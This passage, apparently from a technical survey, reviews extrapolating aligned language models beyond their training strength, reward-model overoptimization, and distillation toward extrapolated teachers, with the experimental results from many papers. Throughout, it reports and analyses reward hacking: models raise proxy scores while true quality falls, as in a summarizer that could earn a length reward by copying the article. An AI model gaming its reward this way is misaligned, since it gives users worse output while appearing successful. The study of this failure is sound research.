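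Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive the same condition for soft best-of-n sampling. Ordinary best-of-n draws n responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The soft version picks one at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the score. True quality is highest at the selection strength where the covariance between quality and the reward model's score (converted to a percentile) reaches zero. They find this strength numerically from a sample of responses scored for both true quality and reward.

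For token-by-token mixing, the variance result holds for the next token after any fixed text. The total over a response can still fall, because a higher λ may make an early token more likely that leads to continuations where the two models hardly differ.

A simple case shows how a useful log ratio can turn harmful. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, a 2026 paper of that title, models the scores of correct and wrong answers as two normal distributions. Correct answers have the higher mean, but wrong answers vary more. Best-of-n then helps at first, and later fails because the highest scores of all belong to wrong answers. Applied to the log ratio, the same assumptions give an exact formula for the mixture:

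log odds of a correct answer = starting log odds + λ × (difference in means) − λ² × (difference in variances) / 2

Suppose the log ratio is 1 nat higher on average for correct answers than for wrong ones, and its variance is 0.25 larger for wrong answers. At λ = 1, which is the aligned model, the odds of a correct answer are 2.4 times those of the reference model and still rising with λ. They peak at 7.4 times at λ = 4 and fall back to the reference model's odds at λ = 8. The aligned model's odds alone therefore don't show that the improvement will reverse.

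### Overoptimization in trained models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored its outputs with the gold model. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

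With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, two curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The fitted constants a and b, which the paper writes as α and β, are unrelated to the regularization strength. In the best-of-n curve, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and disappears at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. In the reinforcement learning curve, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to about 10 nats.

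They attribute the two constants to different flaws in the proxy. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimizing it still improves true quality, but more slowly than the proxy score suggests. Such noise affects a. They attribute the eventual decline, which b captures, mostly to responses unlike the proxy's training data, where its scores stop tracking quality. Larger proxies had a smaller b.

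In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It determined how far the model moved along the curve but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. If that holds elsewhere, retraining at β/λ only moves the model further along the same curve. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method isn't necessarily safe for another.

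*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning can also stall near a bad output if the proxy scores it above the current average but below the best output. Extrapolation involves no training, so it can't stall this way. This is one reason an extrapolated model and a retrained one can differ even with the same reward.

Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern with DPO and similar methods, even though these have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven regularization strengths each, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Win rates mostly rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Models trained with weak regularization often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest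 showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a parabola in d fitted them about as well.

They measured how much of the variation in the log ratio could be predicted from response length alone. Length explained more of it in small models and in models that strong regularization had kept close to the reference. Developers have most reason to extrapolate from strongly regularized models, but the log ratio of such a model may consist largely of a preference for length, which a higher λ would amplify.

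How far it pays to go also depends on how much preference data went into the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further movement brings no more gain and risks overoptimization. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. It held for best-of-n and also for tilting, the same exponential reweighting that raising λ performs with the implicit reward.

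Because of the logarithm, adding comparisons helps only slowly. Increasing their number from 3,000 to 300,000 raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6, which increases the possible gain by about 25%. For moderate changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of λ, so the largest useful λ should grow even more slowly than log M. The constants vary between models and tasks, so the law alone isn't enough to determine a safe λ.

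### Why the rarest errors decide the outcome

A proxy can have a small typical error and still fail if its largest errors are large enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy and no gain in utility. To raise the average reward by about c, such a policy gives a total probability of about c/t to responses with a reward above t. The KL divergence this requires shrinks toward zero as t grows.

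If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as β falls. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails, but they doubt that real errors are independent of utility.

The log ratio of two language models can't have a heavy upper tail, even if the training reward did. The aligned probabilities sum to 1, so the average of exp(s) under the reference model is also 1. Responses with a log ratio of t or more therefore have a total probability of at most exp(−t) under the reference model. This rules out reaching a huge log ratio with almost no KL divergence. The bound still allows the junk token, because its reference probability of 0.000001 is far below the permitted 0.1.

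*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives how errors in the score affect best-of-n when true quality is bounded and n grows very large. With normally distributed errors, quality keeps improving toward the maximum. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average of a random response. If the errors are normal but largest for the worst responses, quality can fall below that average, because the highest scores then go to bad responses with large positive errors.

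In practice, they found few such failures. Across 65 combinations of tasks and reward models, with 32 responses per prompt, the only declines supported by the evidence were in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems, no reward model showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer. When one was given only the answer, quality peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by 6 percentage points at n = 256.

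These results are less reassuring for extrapolation, because best-of-n can make any response at most n times likelier than it was under the reference model, while extrapolation has no such limit on how much it can amplify a single token. With n = 1,000, the junk token in the example could reach at most 0.1%, whereas λ = 10 gives it 99.9%. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also proves that, for a broad class of rewards, best-of-n avoids the severe failures that heavy tails can cause in KL-regularized training.

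Softer selection helps somewhat. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments with small reward models, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen strength kept the peak quality that ordinary best-of-n lost at large n. When the proxy consistently disagreed with true quality, it was best not to optimize. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports only a modest benefit for robot control. Very soft selection lost most of the gain from steering, and no single strength was best for both safety and task success. The best strength can also vary between prompts, so *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the shape of the reward's tail for each prompt.

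Stopping a sweep at the first decline may also miss the best setting, because quality can fall and then rise again. This can happen if the top 10% of scores belong to good responses, the top 0.1% to bad ones and the top 0.001% to good ones again. Khalaf and colleagues' claim that quality has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward is therefore too strong. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version for best-of-n, in which quality has no more turning points than the curve relating it to the proxy's ranking. They also prove that no finite pool of responses can show that quality will keep rising beyond the pool's size. Similarly, a sweep over λ can't show that quality will keep rising beyond the largest λ tested. In the junk-token example, the good token's probability rises until λ = 4, where it reaches 98%, then falls to 31% by λ = 7.

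## Comparisons with models retrained at weaker regularization

Comparing an extrapolated model with a retrained one helps distinguish approximation failures from reward failures. Liu and colleagues made the first such comparisons. Later studies add evidence at values of λ above 1 from image generators and, less directly, from one 7-billion-parameter language model.

### The founding experiments

Liu and colleagues tried logit mixing on four tasks, each time with a model aligned at β = 0.1. They expected the combined models to perform similarly enough to the retrained ones to guide the choice of β, but not to match them exactly.

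| Task | Language model | λ values | Retrained models | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a length reward | T5-small | several | yes | length reward, PaLM 2 as judge |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | T5-Large | 0.5, 0.67, 1, 2, 5, 10 | yes | PaLM 2 as judge, pairwise accuracy |
| Rewriting arguments | PaLM 2 | eight values from 0.011 to 10 | none | sample outputs |
| Chat | Zephyr-7b | 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 | only at λ = 0.5 | GPT-4 scores on MT-Bench |

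T5-small and T5-Large are older Google models with about 60 million and 770 million parameters. PaLM 2 is a much larger Google model from 2023.

The Reddit experiment is the main test of extrapolation. Liu and colleagues trained one T5-Large model to write summaries and used another as its reward model. The six values of λ correspond to regularization strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01. For each of 1,000 test posts, they gave PaLM 2 two summaries in random order and had it pick the better one. They used this method to compare the combined and retrained models with the reference model, the original aligned model and each other.

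The win rates of the combined and retrained models agreed well, even above λ = 1. Some extrapolated models beat the original aligned model. Retraining with weaker regularization also helped, so the original β had been too high. With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the agreement rules out only large differences.

A second version of the experiment used DPO, again at β = 0.1. The sweep favored values of λ below 1, so the original regularization had been too weak. The combined and retrained models' win rates were again correlated. β = 0.1 was therefore too strong for one training method and too weak for the other, so β alone doesn't show whether extrapolation is likely to help.

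### Similar win rates, different probabilities

Pairwise accuracy gave a less favorable result on the same task. It measures how often a model gives a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred in a pair of existing summaries. The combined and retrained models had similar accuracy at small λ, but the gap widened as λ grew. Liu and colleagues had expected this because they consider the formula a poor approximation above λ = 1.

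Both results can be true because the two measures use different text. A win rate depends on summaries the model writes itself, which consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability. Pairwise accuracy depends on the probabilities of fixed summaries, which can include words the model would almost never produce. Suppose a 30-token summary contains a word with probability 0.001 under the retrained model and 0.00002 under the extrapolated one. Neither model would normally write that word, so a judge would see almost no difference between them. But the word lowers the extrapolated model's average log-probability by 0.13 nats per token relative to the retrained model's, which could reverse a close comparison.

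Token-by-token mixing can add to the gap. Above λ = 1, the normalizer at each step grows with λ, and the product of these normalizers differs between summaries, which can change how the summaries rank.

Two models can also have the same win rate against the reference model, say 70%, while writing quite different summaries. Win rates may be good enough for a developer who only wants to find a promising β. But the pairwise result is more relevant to anyone who needs the retrained model's probabilities, and it is a reason not to rely on extrapolation.

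### A reward that both models exploit

The length experiment is a simple example of reward failure. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-small to summarize news articles, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for all others. As λ rose, both the combined and the retrained models earned more reward, and their summaries had similar length distributions. But PaLM 2 preferred these summaries to the reference model's less and less often. The combined models successfully approximated the retrained ones, but both became worse at summarizing. As Liu and colleagues point out, a model could earn the full reward by copying the article and stopping at the right length.

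The task is easy for extrapolation because the reward can't exceed 0. At β = 0.1, the exact optimum multiplies the odds of a rewarded length by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reference model hit the range 10% of the time, an ideal aligned model would hit it 99.96% of the time, and raising λ would change almost nothing. Close agreement on this reward is therefore weak evidence that the method would work for a reward that isn't already near its maximum.

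### Two tests without a matching retrained model

The argument-rewriting model, which copied its input and inserted stray characters at λ = 5, was a version of PaLM 2. Its reward came from a second PaLM 2 model, trained on human labels of whether a text added content. At λ = 0.011, a text about student debt included an invented point about low-income borrowers. At λ = 2, the text no longer included that point and still read naturally.

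This is a qualitative result from a very small dataset, with 60 examples for reinforcement learning, 20 for validation and 11 for evaluation. Training ran for 1,000 steps, so the model may have learned quirks of those 60 prompts that extrapolation would amplify. Liu and colleagues also wrote a prompt for an automatic rater, but the rater would check only whether the text contained extra arguments, so a verbatim copy would pass. They did not train a model at β = 0.02, so the cause of the damage at λ = 5 remains unclear.

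Zephyr-7b, a chat model based on Mistral 7B, behaved similarly. Asked how to make a fake credit card, the reference model listed the steps and the aligned model refused. At λ = 10 the extrapolated model still refused, but some words ran together and others had stray capital letters. Both models ran with 4-bit weights to save memory, which may have contributed to these errors. Rounding the weights changes every logit slightly, and at λ = 10 the two models' logits are multiplied by 10 and −9 before being added. If their rounding errors are independent and equally large, the combined error is about 13 times as large as either.

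For a quantitative test, Liu and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions on which GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. The score peaked near λ = 1, so extrapolation offered little improvement. It was nearly as high at λ = 0.5, and they guessed that this setting would preserve more of the reference model's mathematical ability. To check, they retrained Zephyr at β = 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench and solved 30.0% of grade-school math problems, compared with 7.37 and 12.7% for the original. The sweep had therefore helped them find a useful setting, but it was an interpolated one, and they retrained no chat model for any λ above 1.

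### Image generators

*DeRaDiff*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, has the most systematic comparison above λ = 1. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image over many steps. At each step it draws the next, less noisy version from a normal distribution whose mean a neural network predicts. *DeRaDiff* combines the normal distributions of the reference and aligned models at every step:

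1 / combined variance = (1 − λ) / reference variance + λ / aligned variance

An invalid variance can't explain the errors measured above λ = 1. In the experiments, the noise schedule gives both models the same variance, so the combined variance is unchanged at every λ, and the combined mean is λ × aligned mean + (1 − λ) × reference mean. At λ = 2, the combined variance would be invalid if the aligned variance were at least twice the reference variance.

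They aligned Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) at six strengths between 500 and 10,000, using a version of DPO for images. They then used each aligned model to approximate the other five. This gave 15 interpolations and 15 extrapolations, with λ as high as 20. Three automatic metrics scored images for 500 prompts. PickScore and HPS v2 predict human preferences, and CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt. Starting from the model aligned at β = 2,000, the results were:

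| Metric | Aligned model | Retrained, β = 1,000 | Extrapolated, λ = 2 | Retrained, β = 500 | Extrapolated, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.2313 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 |
| HPS v2 | 0.2921 | 0.2919 | 0.2918 | 0.2869 | 0.2852 |
| CLIP | 0.3752 | 0.3757 | 0.3738 | 0.3628 | 0.3643 |

The PickScore row shows both kinds of failure. At λ = 2 the extrapolated model lost 0.0017 while the retrained model lost nothing, so the approximation caused the whole decline. At λ = 4 the extrapolated model lost 0.0070 and the retrained model, SDXL at β = 500, lost 0.0040. *DeRaDiff* describes that retrained model as reward-hacked, so a little over half of the decline came from training too far and the rest from the approximation.

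*DeRaDiff* mainly presents these differences as percentages of the score, which makes them look tiny. But the retrained models' scores also differ very little, with a standard deviation of only 0.0014 across their six average PickScores. The mean absolute error for interpolation was 0.00036, about a quarter of that standard deviation. For extrapolation it was 0.0049, more than three times the standard deviation and 14 times the interpolation error. On the other two metrics, and on all three for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, extrapolation errors were two to five times as large as interpolation errors.

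Extrapolated models also scored lower on average than the retrained models they were meant to approximate, on every metric and for both image generators. A developer relying on the sweep could therefore reject a weaker β that would have worked well. A few bad cases account for much of the average error. For CLIP scores with SDXL, the median extrapolation error was 0.0016, a third of the mean and slightly below the median for interpolation. Extrapolation became gradually less accurate as the gap between the original and target regularization strengths widened.

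This pattern suggests that extrapolation can be avoided by training one model with weak regularization and interpolating back towards the reference model. The researchers tried this with SDXL models that had become reward-hacked at low β, using each to approximate the model trained at β = 2,000. They compared images using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when two sets of images are more alike. Interpolation reduced the distance from 73.0 to 50.7 for a severely reward-hacked model, but only from 50.0 to 48.4 for a mildly reward-hacked one. Images from the interpolated and retrained models sometimes looked different even when their scores were close. The approach still replaces a set of training runs with one, and each SDXL run took about 336 GPU-hours.

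### Newer chat models

In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) tested λ up to 2 on four Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They added one layer at the bottom of the reference model and trained only that layer with DPO, rather than tuning a complete second model. They run the input through the model once with the new layer and once without it, then combine the two sets of logits using λ. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 measure how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to those of a fixed competitor, and GSM8K contains grade-school math problems.

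| λ | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length (%) | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 7.43 | 7.01 | 82.2 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 14.2 | 8.17 | 7.53 | 77.8 |
| 1 | 45.1 | 25.7 | 8.21 | 6.70 | 72.7 |
| 1.5 | 50.8 | 30.7 | 8.48 | 5.94 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 31.0 | 8.51 | 5.58 | 65.5 |

Preference scores kept rising above λ = 1 and then leveled off, while mathematics and follow-up answers got worse. In one example, the first question was a logic puzzle about parked cars, and the second asked for the car colors from last to first. The model ignored the puzzle and listed generally popular car colors. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. An extra round of supervised training on multi-turn dialogue made the decline much smaller.

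Part of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. On Llama 3.1-8B, raising λ from 1 to 2 increased the AlpacaEval win rate from 17.9% to 21.1%, but the length-adjusted rate rose only from 20.5% to 20.9%. The model also always chose the most likely token, so the scores don't cover unlikely tokens that would appear only under random sampling. Zhu and colleagues trained no models at β/λ to match the extrapolated ones, so we can't use these results to tell approximation failures from reward failures.

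### When extrapolation beats retraining

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper by an overlapping team, repeats these results and adds a test of ordinary logit mixing with two complete models at λ = 2. The larger models improved, but results for the smaller ones were mixed or worse.

| Model | Original β | Arena-Hard, λ = 1 (%) | Arena-Hard, λ = 2 (%) | MT-Bench second turn, λ = 1 | MT-Bench second turn, λ = 2 |
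|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 7.80 | 8.28 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.01 | 26.2 | 36.3 | 7.28 | 7.45 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.005 | 11.6 | 19.8 | 6.51 | 5.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.001 | 15.6 | 9.9 | 6.68 | 6.59 |

Model size may not be the only reason for this difference. The smaller models were tuned with weaker regularization and a higher learning rate, so they may already have been closer to the point where they deteriorate. Their AlpacaEval scores at λ = 2 are identical to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error, so the table omits that benchmark.

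At λ = 2, Qwen2.5-7B got better at follow-up questions with two complete models but worse with the added layer. So even with the same base model and preference data, the same λ can have opposite effects depending on which parameters were trained.

The paper's hyperparameter tests also include a Qwen2.5-7B model trained at β = 0.005, exactly the strength that λ = 2 should imitate. The paper doesn't compare the two, but its figures make the comparison possible:

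| Qwen2.5-7B model | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, β = 0.01 | 20.9 | 25.2 | 45.5 |
| Retrained, β = 0.005 | 22.3 | 26.9 | 46.7 |
| Extrapolated, λ = 2 | 34.7 | 36.5 | 58.0 |

On Arena-Hard, extrapolation gained 12.5 percentage points and retraining gained 1.2. Extrapolation therefore failed to approximate retraining here, even though the extrapolated model did better. A developer who saw 58% in the sweep and then retrained at β = 0.005 would have ended up with a lower score.

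The likely explanation is that neither training run reached its optimum. Both lasted one pass over the data at a low learning rate, so training length probably limited how far the models moved more than β did. In DPO, halving β halves the initial gradient, but common optimizers such as Adam largely cancel changes in gradient size, so the two runs may have taken very similar steps. Extrapolation doubles the change in the logits regardless of what limited it.

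The learning rate mattered far more than β in these tests. At β = 0.005, the retrained model scored 46.7% on Arena-Hard, but 9.7% when the learning rate was ten times higher. In theory, each regularization strength has one optimal model, but in practice the retrained model depends on the whole training recipe. A mismatch between the extrapolated and retrained models may therefore reflect poor training as much as poor extrapolation.

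*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* also tested reasoning models. In one test, the researchers trained an added layer to make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer with very little reasoning, then extrapolated in the opposite direction by setting λ below 0. At λ = −0.25, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, and from 36.7% to 44.2% on the 2025 AIME. The size of these gains is uncertain because each competition has only 30 problems, which the model attempted eight times.

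Even interpolation produced abrupt changes in this experiment. Between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, the average answer to the 2024 problems shrank from 8,718 tokens to 712, and accuracy fell from 42.9% to 11.3%. A plausible cause is an early choice between reasoning at length and answering at once, since token-by-token mixing handles that kind of choice worst. A sweep with widely spaced values of λ could easily miss such a jump.

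In these studies, the only language models compared with a retrained counterpart above λ = 1 are T5 models with fewer than a billion parameters and this one Qwen model. None makes this comparison for large models that learned long reasoning or tool use through reinforcement learning. The studies also don't report how much retrained models differ when only the random seed changes, so it is unclear how close a match to expect.

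## Training a student toward an extrapolated teacher

Distillation trains a single student to imitate the combination of two models, which avoids running both for every token. The student learns its target imperfectly, so it may miss some of the target's errors as well as some of its gains.

### Distillation as reinforcement learning

The older way to distill a model is to train the student on text the teacher wrote, but the student then never practices continuing its own partial answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers. At each token the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write the same thing, and the token receives the score

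log teacher probability − log student probability

Training makes tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely. The score, averaged over the student's answers, is the negative of the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so training shrinks that divergence. Each token gets its own score, whereas a reward for a correct final answer gives one number for thousands of tokens.

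*Learning beyond Teacher*, from February 2026, connects this to the objective of preference tuning. Subtracting the log-probability under any reference model from both terms leaves the score unchanged:

(log teacher − log reference) − (log student − log reference)

On average, the first bracket is the log ratio and the second is the student's KL divergence from the reference model. On-policy distillation is therefore reinforcement learning with the log ratio as the reward and β = 1. The paper then multiplies the reward by λ, so training maximizes

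λ × average log ratio − KL(student ‖ reference)

The optimum is the geometric mixture with weight λ. It equals the teacher at λ = 1 and an extrapolated teacher above that, where the paper calls the method ExOPD. The score of a token becomes

(log teacher − log student) + (λ − 1) × (log teacher − log reference)

Once the student matches the teacher, the first part is zero and only the second still updates the student. If the student starts as the reference model, its initial scores are exactly λ times those of ordinary distillation. At first, λ therefore changes only the size of the updates, and the two methods diverge as the student moves away from the reference model.

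The exact gradient also credits each token with the scores of all later tokens. Like other work on on-policy distillation, *Learning beyond Teacher* credits each token only with its own score. With this shortcut, even a perfect student would reproduce the token-by-token mixture instead of the exact one, so this kind of distillation has the same approximation error as mixing logits. In the earlier two-step example at λ = 2, the student would choose B half the time, compared with 89% under the full objective.

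### Passing the teacher on Qwen3-4B

The paper's two teachers are Qwen3-4B models trained by reinforcement learning, one for competition mathematics and one for programming. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training used no KL penalty, so there was no original β, and λ can't be interpreted as retraining at β/λ. ExOPD therefore extrapolates only the implicit reward here.

They then distilled each teacher back into the original Qwen3-4B, which also served as the reference model. Each run lasted 50 steps of 1,024 answers, with λ between 0.25 and 1.5. The mathematics test had 120 problems from the AIME and HMMT contests. The student answered each problem 32 times, sampling from its full distribution, so unlikely tokens could appear.

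Between λ = 0 and λ = 1, accuracy and answer length rose steadily from the original model's level to the teacher's. At λ = 1.25 the student passed its teacher:

| Model | Mathematics average (%) | Code average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Teacher after 100 more steps | 46.9 | not reported |
| Ordinary distillation | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| ExOPD, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

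ExPO, which extrapolates the teacher's weights, gave 45.8% and 61.0%. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and scores could fall. *Learning beyond Teacher* attributes this to the student optimizing for the largest log ratios, some of which are errors. Answers got longer as λ rose.

Each mathematics average has a standard error of at most 0.8 percentage points from sampling the answers, not counting variation between training runs. A gain of 2 points over the teacher is probably real, but a gain of half a point could easily be noise.

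The extra 100 steps of reinforcement learning used twice as many sampled answers as the ExOPD run and gained less. But the teacher was still far from its limit. A mathematics teacher trained for 1,200 steps instead of 500 scored 51.9%, and ExOPD improved on it by only 0.3 points. In mathematics, extrapolation seems to have produced gains earlier that longer training would have produced anyway. The gain held up better in code, where ExOPD added 1.2 points to a longer-trained teacher that scored 63.1%.

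### Retests and the choice of reference

Two other teams later ran ExOPD at λ = 1.25 on Qwen3 students. In *REOPD*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with specialized Qwen3-4B teachers. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested five teacher-student pairs on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Study | Teacher | Student | Ordinary distillation (%) | ExOPD (%) |
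|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-4B, specialized | Qwen3-4B | 46.3 | 47.5 |
| Sun and colleagues, code | Qwen3-4B, specialized | Qwen3-4B | 62.6 | 61.7 |
| Fang, Zhong and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.9 | 47.1 |
| Fang, Zhong and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-1.7B | 43.2 | 45.0 |
| Fang, Zhong and colleagues | MiMo-7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Fang, Zhong and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | 62.8 | 67.1 |
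| Fang, Zhong and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-8B | 65.7 | 67.0 |

The mathematics result held in all but one pair. The code result is unclear. In Sun and colleagues' sweep, the code score fell at λ = 1.25 and then rose to its highest value, 63.6%, at λ = 1.5, which looks more like noise than a trend.

The large loss came with the MiMo teacher, the only one from outside the Qwen family. The reference model in these runs was the student's starting checkpoint, so the log ratio included every difference between a MiMo model and a Qwen model, not only what the teacher had learned from reinforcement learning. Even within the Qwen family, Fang, Zhong and colleagues found that the average gap in log-probability between a 4B teacher and a 1.7B student was 3.5 times as large at tokens for wording and formatting as at mathematical tokens. A λ above 1 amplifies those differences in style too.

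*Learning beyond Teacher* recommends using the teacher's checkpoint from before reinforcement learning as a cleaner reference. With the specialized 4B teachers and a 1.7B student, switching to that reference improved ExOPD in mathematics and code. This takes more compute because the reference is then as large as the teacher, and developers often don't release such checkpoints. The choice of reference can't explain everything, though, since the student's starting checkpoint worked for the other four pairs that Fang, Zhong and colleagues tried.

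### Amplifying only where student and teacher agree

Sun and colleagues trace the instability to using one λ for every token. REOPD leaves the ordinary part of the score alone and replaces λ − 1 in the second part with γ × q, where q depends on the token and γ on the batch of answers. With x as the teacher's log-probability of the sampled token minus the student's,

q = exp[−(eˣ − x − 1) / 0.007]

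When the two probabilities are equal, q is 1 and the token gets the full amplification. If the teacher's probability is 10% higher than the student's, q drops to about 0.5. If it is a third higher, q is below 0.002 and the token gets almost none. The batch factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks when the log ratios in a batch are large or when much of their total magnitude comes from tokens with a low q.

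This rule should also limit how much rare tokens are inflated. Once the student gives a rare token noticeably more probability than the teacher does, q collapses and the amplification stops.

REOPD scored 47.7% in mathematics and 63.5% in code, about the same as the best fixed λ for each task (47.5% and 63.6%), so its advantage is that it avoids the sweep over λ. In an ablation, which tokens were amplified mattered more than the average amount of amplification. Setting q to 1 everywhere, which turns the method into uniform extrapolation with an adaptive λ of at most 2, lowered the mathematics score to 43.4%, below ordinary distillation. With q in place, the average weight still rose to about 1.85 by the end of training without such a loss.

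### Capping the distance from the teacher

D²-OPD (Fang, Wang and Pei, November 2026), whose bound on rare tokens appeared earlier, builds a target from the teacher's 16 most likely tokens after every partial answer. It first extrapolates strongly and measures the target's KL divergence from the teacher. If the divergence exceeds a limit ε, the method searches for the extrapolation weight that makes it equal ε.

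A limit of ε = 1 nat is fairly loose, since it lets the target put all its probability on any token to which the teacher gives at least 37%. Even so, the limit took effect at more than 60% of positions early in training and at about a third later. Where it doesn't take effect, a milder penalty on distance still applies, and the default setting corresponds to λ = 20.

The method's direction also combines two log ratios, one measured from the teacher's earlier checkpoint and one from the student's starting point, with more weight on whichever of those two models is closer to the teacher. Its loss uses forward KL divergence, which averages over the target's tokens, whereas ordinary on-policy distillation averages over tokens the student samples. The forward version can therefore teach the student tokens that the student almost never writes.

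They tested three pairs in which the student was a base model, meaning one without instruction tuning. The scores are average accuracies on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2023 AMC, an easier contest.

| Teacher | Student | Student before training (%) | Ordinary distillation (%) | ExOPD (%) | Best other baseline (%) | D²-OPD (%) | Teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.58 | 27.57 | 32.08 | 37.74 | 47.19 | 77.80 |
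| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 4.84 | 14.22 | 20.02 | 20.80 | 22.31 | 34.67 |
| Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-8B-Base | 27.35 | 38.91 | 33.78 | 44.51 | 46.27 | 78.44 |

Extrapolation helped students catch up faster, but none came near its teacher's performance. No earlier checkpoint was available for the Qwen3-30B teacher, so the student's starting point served as the reference. ExOPD then scored 5 points below ordinary distillation, while D²-OPD scored 7 points above it using the same log ratio. The direction was evidently usable, and the fault lay in how ExOPD followed it. D²-OPD's gain can't all be attributed to the cap, because the method also changed the loss and the set of tokens.

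Ablations on the Qwen3-8B pair separate these parts:

| Version of D²-OPD | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 47.19 |
| Without the milder penalty | 45.59 |
| Only the student's starting point as reference | 45.12 |
| Ordinary direction of the KL divergence | 44.36 |
| Only the teacher's earlier checkpoint as reference | 44.27 |
| Without the hard cap | 43.30 |
| Without the cap or the penalty | 42.73 |
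| Without extrapolation | 34.22 |

Extrapolation accounts for 13 of the nearly 20 points that separate the full method from ordinary distillation. The cap adds about 4. With neither cap nor penalty, the weight could rise to 10,000, which puts almost all of the target's probability on the one of the 16 tokens with the largest log ratio. A student trained that way still beat one trained without extrapolation by 8.5 points, probably because of the 16-token shortlist. The two references did about equally well here, which suggests that the choice of reference matters less once something limits the distance.

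A looser cap sometimes works better. For the Qwen3-30B pair, the score rose from 43.21% at ε = 1 to 48.45% at ε = 16, the loosest setting tested. Developers would therefore have to tune ε much as they tune λ.

Fang, Wang and Pei trained each configuration once, on one model family, and tested only mathematics. ExOPD at λ = 1 is in theory the same method as ordinary distillation, but the two runs scored 26.08% and 27.57%, so differences of a point or two between rows may be noise. The benefit of extrapolation is far larger than that. The benefit of the cap is less certain, though all nine capped settings they tried on this pair beat the uncapped run, scoring from 45.00% to 47.83%.

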